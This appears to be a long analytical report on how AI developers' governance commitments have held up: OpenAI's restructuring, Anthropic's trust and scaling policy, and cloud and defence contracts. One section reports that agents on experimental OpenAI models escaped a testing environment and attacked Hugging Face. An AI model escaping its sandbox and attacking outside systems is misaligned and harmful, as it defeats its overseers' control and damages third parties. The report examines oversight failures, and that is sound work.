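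On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups had also opposed the plan, and Musk was suing to block it, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit. But they had the clearest legal power to stop the deal, and OpenAI could not win them over with shares or jobs.

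In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching a charitable trust. It called the mission its "North Star" and argued that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against "intense competition from for-profit companies". The reasoning is that a laboratory can do little to make AGI go well unless it builds some of the best models, which takes more capital than investors will provide on unusual terms.

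OpenAI's need for capital is a better argument for lifting the cap on profits than for ending the nonprofit's control. Donations would not have paid for its models, and the commercial business made the nonprofit very rich. But OpenAI eventually completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control, which suggests that investors could accept this.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, approximately, and their profits are no longer capped. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class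 N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them, regardless of the size of its stake.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI made its commitments to California in a signed agreement with the state Attorney General's Office, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its commitments to Delaware are mostly the same, and were conditions for Jennings's statement that she did not object to the deal. The safety commitment departs furthest from ordinary company law. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, which they would usually weigh as well.

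The Foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | The Foundation's board; both attorneys general | The Foundation's board may choose to give up its Class N shares |
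| The company needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission or sell itself | The Foundation's board; California's attorney general | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | Both attorneys general; in theory, shareholders | OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" |
| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, under a contract with the company; both attorneys general | Its members are part-time directors |
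| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission | California's attorney general | The notice comes with no veto |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | California's attorney general | OpenAI writes the report |

These commitments are binding. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the California memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. A new chief executive could not delete it as OpenAI deleted its ban on military use. But members of the public cannot enforce it, and both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may take less interest.

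The nonprofit also shows signs of depending on the business it controls. It is the only party to the memorandum besides California, but a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's commercial operating company signed for it. If the Foundation's directors decided to hand over their Class N shares, the attorney general would have three weeks to find a legal ground for stopping them.

OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter, which contains the stop-and-assist promise, and described it as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. In April 2026 it issued new principles that leave out stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The old Charter was still on its website in September. An attorney general could probably sue if OpenAI took the Charter down, but would find it much harder to make the company help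 a competitor.

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* had asked Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups, said the final restructuring was contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

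None of these terms would prevent another walkout. Even if a court ordered the Foundation to keep its powers, it couldn't make employees work for a chief executive they reject. OpenAI now employs thousands of people, so moving the whole staff to one rival would be harder than in 2023, but a board that dismissed Altman again would still need most of them to stay.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped fund OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI. He had no single signed contract setting out the founders' promises, and relied largely on emails and OpenAI's founding documents. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She left open whether those exchanges had created a charitable trust.

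MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Bonta's office had declined to join the case and told Musk in June 2025 that it would not reconsider. When the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. He was right that their decision did not end the case, because California's memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

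Musk lost anyway when a jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The verdict doesn't bind other courts, so it did not settle whether a donor can ever enforce a founding promise. Still, few private plaintiffs will have as much money as Musk or know as much about what the founders told each other. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general are far easier to enforce, because they are in a signed document that specifies which court will hear disputes.

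The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, notes that he gave no details of when or why. The requests are evidence against Public Citizen's description of the committee as a rubber stamp, although a short delay costs the company much less than a cancelled product or a lost customer.

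### The first year under the commitments

A much harder test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

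These were safety and security decisions, so if they reached the directors and the committee, both should have considered only the mission. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the decisions reached them. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but its best-known power is to stop a release, and these models caused the damage before OpenAI released them. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support the committee's oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

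The Foundation did meet one deadline. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* reports that nine of the eleven Foundation directors still sat on both boards after his appointment, and that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum.

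Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon. If "safety and security" covers only dangerous capabilities and accidents, a dispute over a government's surveillance programme might be decided by weighing profit against purpose in the ordinary way. The outcome would then depend on the directors, most of whom also serve the business. The Economic Security Project says a coalition of California groups has asked Bonta to review the whole arrangement before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

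On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and he could have brought either against a company with no charter or nonprofit parent. The 2025 commitments could still be used as evidence, since unfair competition under California law includes unlawful and misleading business practices.

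Bonta may have had practical reasons for this choice. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, his office would have to show what directors considered in private, or that they failed to make a decision they should have made. The memorandum sets no financial penalties either, whereas the unfair competition statute allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants court orders that would change how it works.

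California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

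If Bonta wins on that point, a voluntary policy could become partly enforceable. OpenAI could still change its policies, but it could face penalties for falsely telling the public that it followed them. Companies can reduce that risk by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework as the document that California's AI safety statute would hold it to. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than OpenAI's existing voluntary Preparedness Framework. Under the voluntary document, OpenAI works with outside parties to test its models, but under the enforceable one it "may solicit and obtain input".

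## Anthropic's trust and its revised safety policy

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 the company published two commitments that were supposed to restrain it as it grew. One was a trust, whose members would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of its directors. The trust now has the right to choose four of the seven. The other was the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

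### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic amended its charter in 2023 to create Class T, a type of share that only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. It carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. The trust began with one of five board seats and was to get a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has since grown to seven members.

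The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Shah is the only one left of the original five, who included Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

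None of the four trustees is best known for work on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about the industry, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That could matter if the trustees ever had to decide whether Anthropic's executives were wrong about a technical danger.

Four directors out of seven could dismiss the chief executive, which is probably the strongest threat the trust has. Its other powers are weaker than press reports sometimes suggest. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing says the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily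 management. Trustees who disliked a contract would have to either persuade the directors to stop it or replace them.

The same seems to be true of releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule requiring Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on such a decision. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

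The trust has also gone months without the board majority it is entitled to. Its fourth appointee, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee, resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by loops, points out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei's side would have won any vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

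### Who can override the trust

Anthropic said from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. The company presented this as a failsafe for an untested design. That is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else could easily correct them if they behaved badly.

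In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's. The paper judged Anthropic's to be the better model but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, a power Fortune called a "kill switch". OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation.

For three years, critics' main complaint was that Anthropic didn't publish the percentages of investor support needed to override the trust, so outsiders couldn't tell whether doing so would take nearly all the investors or just a few large ones. As loops found, the charter contains no override. It allows the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agrees, so any way of removing the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not released. The charter also refers to a separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the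 time, that might bind the trust to appoint particular directors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, describes two new classes of stock that carry votes but no share of profits. Class F is a single share owned by a company that the seven founders control. It has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Class E goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes only on a few specified matters.

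Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people best placed to override it are now insiders rather than investors. This probably makes it harder for a shareholder who wants higher profits to override the trust. It also makes the trust a weaker check on the founders, although they would need the staff's support to overrule it. Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to do something similar to what OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when they forced Altman's return without having a vote.

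The founders' control will last a long time. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company and cast just over half of the votes. New stock can't dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

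Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors bought the stock knowing they would have little say in the company, so keeping the trust does not seem to have hurt the offering much.

Outsiders still have few ways to enforce any of this. As Anthropic originally described it, only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. No attorney general supervises it the way two supervise OpenAI's Foundation. The listing did make it easier for shareholders to sue in defence of the public benefit. They now need only $2 million worth of stock rather than 2% of the company, which would be $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected.

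Such a suit would still be hard to win. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trust is not known to have opposed Anthropic's executives on anything important, so it may have survived because nobody who could remove it has had a reason to.

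### What the 2023 policy promised

The Responsible Scaling Policy became burdensome. Anthropic modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set out the precautions needed for models with a given degree of capability. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and required much stronger protection against theft and abuse. Anthropic would test its models at set intervals during training to see whether they were approaching the next level.

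If a model reached a capability threshold before the precautions were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", in wording that Firstpost later quoted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment in the same way. The commitment applied whatever Anthropic's competitors did, except in extreme emergencies.

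Anthropic widened that exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, which said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to the total risk. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders. Each change was defensible, but Anthropic was relaxing its requirements as it came closer to having to meet them.

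Anthropic is not known to have paused a training run because of the policy, but it applied stronger protections to Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them. So people inside the company followed at least part of the policy when that took real work, though adding filters to a finished model is much cheaper than stopping training on the next one.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

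Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Many of the strictest safeguards moved into a section headed "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and they do not bind Anthropic unless others adopt them. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by" its old commitment to pause.

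An appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" still contains a weaker promise to delay, which applies while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, the promise does not require the company to delay.

Anthropic also added some duties. It must publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and, in some cases, give outside reviewers access to them. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety improvements that it treats as public goals rather than firm commitments. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than under the old policy, but have less basis for saying the company should have stopped.

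The company gave Business Insider two reasons for the change, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) explained further in its announcement. In 2023 it had hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would then turn such policies into law. Several rivals published similar frameworks, but none accepted a duty to pause on Anthropic's terms. Testing was also less precise than the policy assumed. A model could come so close to a threshold that nobody could show it was safe, even though the evidence that it was dangerous was weak. A single company probably could not achieve some of the security measures for the most capable models without a government's help.

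GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on safety frameworks, so some regulation existed. But a rival that writes a weak framework for itself can comply with California's law and keep developing AI while Anthropic pauses.

The trust had only a small formal part in the decision. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (the executive in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could advise against the revision but had no veto. Their appointees also did not make up a majority of the board until Narasimhan joined in April, after the revision. The trustees' advice does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the change or opposed it.

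The revision came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the two concerned different promises. The scaling policy covers what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a model, whereas the limits the Pentagon objected to cover what a customer may do with one. Anthropic could also hardly have designed a new system of risk reports and external reviews within a few days, so the revision was probably not a retreat under government pressure. Fear of losing money can't fully explain both decisions either, because Anthropic loosened the scaling policy and kept the usage limits in the same week.

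### Whether the revision broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. He thinks the popular summary, that Anthropic weakened its promises because of competition, leaves out a lot but "doesn't seem wrong".

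The critics are right that Anthropic's main reason was available in 2023, when its rivals were not bound either. The public learns something from a promise to pause only if the company would keep it when pausing hurts, and pausing nearly always hurts more when competitors carry on. Employees, customers and officials who trusted Anthropic because of the policy had relied on the part Anthropic removed. The company could also have kept the pause as its general rule and used the exception for reckless competitors when necessary, explaining each time why it applied.

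Defenders of the change can reply that the 2023 policy was partly a guess. Anthropic had not defined the safeguards for ASL-4 when it promised to have them ready in time. If nobody could have revised the policy, the company might have had to halt over a requirement that no longer made sense, and a less careful competitor would probably have taken its customers and some of its researchers. Or its staff might have avoided the halt by repeatedly deciding that the model was just below the threshold. That would be worse than an open revision, because the written promise would look intact and the people measuring the risk would have a reason to underestimate it.

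This is a good argument for letting somebody revise the policy, but it doesn't show that the company's leaders should be able to do so without outside consent. Anthropic already had trustees with no financial interest in the outcome, and it could have required their approval for any change that weakened the duty to pause. The trustees might well have approved this change, but they would have had to take responsibility for it, and executives would have had to convince people who had no money to lose if a model was late.

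Management has often used its freedom to revise the policy. Anthropic issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Frequent revision isn't necessarily bad, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, but an outsider who wants to hold the company to its policy first has to check which version is in force.

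### How xAI dropped its public purpose

A company can drop its legal purpose more quietly than it can drop a published policy. Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. By May 2024 xAI had ended that status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. Few people noticed the change until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

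Musk controlled xAI and had no independent trust or nonprofit to persuade. Anthropic would find it harder to drop its purpose, because amending its charter requires both the board and a majority of the votes. The trust chooses most of the board and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so as long as all of the trust's seats are filled, neither could make the change without the other.

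## Microsoft, Google and Amazon: cloud contracts with Israel

In September 2025 Microsoft shut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, under terms that apply to all its customers. Google and Amazon probably could not have done the same without breaking a contract. Their 2021 deal with the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus, reportedly forbids them to restrict how the government uses their services, even for purposes that their ordinary terms prohibit.

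### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft rents out computing power and storage in its data centres under the name Azure. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping agency, used Azure to store recordings of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. People in the unit described the scale as "a million calls an hour". Officers used the recordings to identify bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud to store 'a million calls'* (2025).

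Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. That May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. But Unit 8200 reportedly kept the calls on Microsoft's own servers in Europe, so neither limit explains why the review missed them.

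It seems more likely that staff in Israel did not tell headquarters what they knew. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them former members of Unit 8200, had worked with the unit to build it a separate, more secure area of Azure. It concludes that in the first review, "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has since said it will change how it manages security clearances in certain countries, which suggests that duties of secrecy to a government may have kept some employees from answering their employer's questions.

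Nine days after the Guardian story, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees what the firm had found so far. The reviewers never opened anything the ministry had stored, Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. They read Microsoft's financial statements, emails and internal documents, which showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's account, and Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms.

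Microsoft's promise to protect its customers' privacy made it harder to enforce its ban on mass surveillance. The promise is sensible, since few hospitals or banks would store records with a supplier that might read them. But it meant Microsoft needed outsiders to tell it what the unit was storing. Smith thanked The Guardian for this, saying that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The Decoder notes that nobody examined the data for the final report either, so Microsoft acted on circumstantial evidence.

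Still, Microsoft could have found much of that evidence by itself. The bills and emails were its own, and many must have existed when the first review cleared the ministry in May. The second set of reviewers knew which unit and which kind of data to look for because of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance, but the ban had no known effect on Unit 8200 before then.

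### What made Microsoft act

Employees had been protesting for more than a year. In 2024, some founded No Azure for Apartheid to campaign against Microsoft's Israeli contracts. Protesters interrupted the company's developer conference in May 2025, including a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and in August they got into Smith's office. Microsoft fired two employees over the office protest, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. By late September, The New Arab counted a dozen employees who had been fired or arrested after protests. AFSC, a Quaker campaign group, called on Microsoft to make amends and treat the employees as whistleblowers in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*.

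Some investors also put pressure on Microsoft. On 1 July 2025, 59 shareholders filed a proposal asking the company to report on whether its human rights checks worked, according to *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*, a document supporting the proposal. Their combined stake was worth a little over $80 million, less than 0.003% of the company. Larger investors, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, took up the issue before the annual meeting in December, but Microsoft had already acted by then.

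IHRB concludes that journalism and the legal review that followed it, rather than internal criticism, prompted Microsoft's decision. The timing mostly supports this, because Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian story. But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so employees mattered a great deal. Employees who gave evidence to reporters probably had more effect than those who interrupted speeches, although the protests may have made the story harder for executives to ignore.

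Globes reports that Microsoft also feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where privacy law is strict and where it kept some of the ministry's data. If the unit had stored the calls in Israel, Microsoft would have had less to fear from European regulators and perhaps less reason to act quickly.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) treats the decision as evidence that large technology companies are increasingly able to limit state surveillance. Microsoft could limit it on its own service without a court order, and Israel is not known to have challenged the decision in court. But the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which the Guardian's sources identified as Amazon's. Microsoft may therefore have kept its promise not to support mass surveillance without reducing the surveillance much.

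### What Microsoft kept selling

The suspension covered one unit's use of particular services. Smith told employees that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. According to the June 2026 report, the company still supplies the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI tools, including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, had asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

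Headquarters later investigated its Israeli office, sending a team there in spring 2026 to examine sales to the ministry. Globes reported in May that other military units had also used Azure in ways Microsoft thought broke its terms. Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft Israel, left that month, as did several managers in its governance department, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. The company's announcement said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026). No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its own actions.

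On 7 May the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The June report added few facts to what Smith had told employees nine months earlier, and did not mention the departures in Israel. It did announce that Microsoft will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, and will review how its policies apply when a customer's circumstances change, for example when a war begins. Employees can also now report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal portal.

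The portal might have helped in 2025, when some engineers reportedly knew that the unit was storing raw intelligence. But the reports go to a team inside Microsoft, and the company hasn't given any outsider the power to act on them. Protests continued. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported in July that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to join a workers' revolt.

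### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

Israel wanted its ministries to move their computing to commercial clouds, and in 2021 it chose Google and Amazon over Microsoft. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the finance ministry, said publicly that year the tender prevented the two companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies.

The wording remained secret until October 2025, when The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked finance ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. According to The Wire, which republished +972's article, Israel made two unusual demands because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in Gaza and the West Bank. One was that Google and Amazon could not suspend or limit the government's access, even if the government broke their standard terms of service. A company that suspended or limited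 access would reportedly face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

The other demand concerned foreign courts, which sometimes order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and not tell the customer. Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to alert Israel to such orders by sending its finance ministry a coded payment, an arrangement The Jerusalem Post says was known as the "winking mechanism". The amount would be based on the telephone code of the country that had asked for the data, so 3,900 shekels would mean Italy, whose code is 39. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. A company that agreed to such a term would be promising one government to get around another's secrecy orders.

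Google had described Nimbus differently, saying that Israeli ministries agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was not directed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. But The Intercept (2024) found that the contract referred to separate "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel's finance ministry refused to release because they were confidential. Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson replied that the company had been "very clear" about the policies governing Nimbus and that "nothing has changed", but would not discuss the adjusted terms. The full contract is still not public, so it might contain exceptions that the reporters did not describe. EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises, and said in 2025 that neither had given a substantive answer.

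When Google signed the Nimbus contract, its AI Principles still ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. If the reported terms are accurate, the contract barred Google from cutting off an Israeli agency even for such surveillance. Israel could sue Google for breach of contract, but the public had no way to enforce the principles.

A contract can also bind the supplier's later leaders. Google alone decided to drop the surveillance ban from its principles in 2025, but a new chief executive who wanted to apply a stricter policy to Nimbus would need Israel's consent.

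Staff protests are much less likely to succeed against a contract like this. The employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 got Google to let a contract lapse, but opponents of Nimbus were asking it to break one. Google fired about 50 workers in April 2024 after sit-ins over the deal. The criticism has spread beyond Google's staff. *Google und Israel* (Israelnetz, June 2026) reported that many graduating students had walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

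Israel had good reason to want protection, because a government that runs its tax office or health ministry on foreign servers can't let a supplier switch them off over a boycott or a change of management. Microsoft's suspension probably made this worry seem more justified. But a narrower contract could have guaranteed those services and still let the companies refuse certain uses, such as mass surveillance. It could also have required a long notice period to give the government time to move its data.

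### Amazon and the 3.5 million photographs

On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported that an Israeli army department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The army reportedly wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, to identify people in the photographs and flag suspected militants. The story relied on leaked documents and military sources. Israel had also moved sensitive intelligence to Amazon's cloud under Nimbus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*.

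Amazon's cloud division replied that it respected customers' privacy and had no "visibility" into what they ran on its servers, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. This is not a very good answer, because Microsoft found evidence in its own business records without opening a customer's files, and Amazon presumably keeps similar records of who uses Rekognition and how much. The Guardian also reported that the army department had told Amazon what it planned to do with the photographs.

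In 2020 Amazon stopped American police forces from using its Rekognition service for facial recognition, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Under the reported Nimbus terms, it could not do the same to the Israeli army. This gives Amazon little reason to investigate whether the army is breaking its policies, because if it found violations, it would have to either breach the contract or knowingly let them continue.

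Microsoft kept its right to refuse partly because it lost the Nimbus tender, and it seems to have lost business by using that right. Globes reported that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple products such as desktop software. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

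## Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on Pentagon use

Unlike Microsoft, which enforced a ban its customer had already accepted, Anthropic had to decide whether to keep limits its customer wanted removed. From autumn 2025 the Pentagon pressed the company to allow any lawful use of Claude, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. This finding allows the Pentagon to exclude the supplier from defence work. Anthropic sued, and the court papers show in unusual detail what happened to a developer's limits under pressure.

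### What Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work and supplied through partner companies. One partner was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

Anthropic loosened its usage policy for defence customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the defence version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

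The Pentagon accepted both limits at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon then gave Anthropic a two-year award of up to $200 million in July 2025.

Journalists later sued for and obtained paperwork from this award and the three parallel ones. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to brief officials, join simulated crises and help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told the outlet that this cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits.

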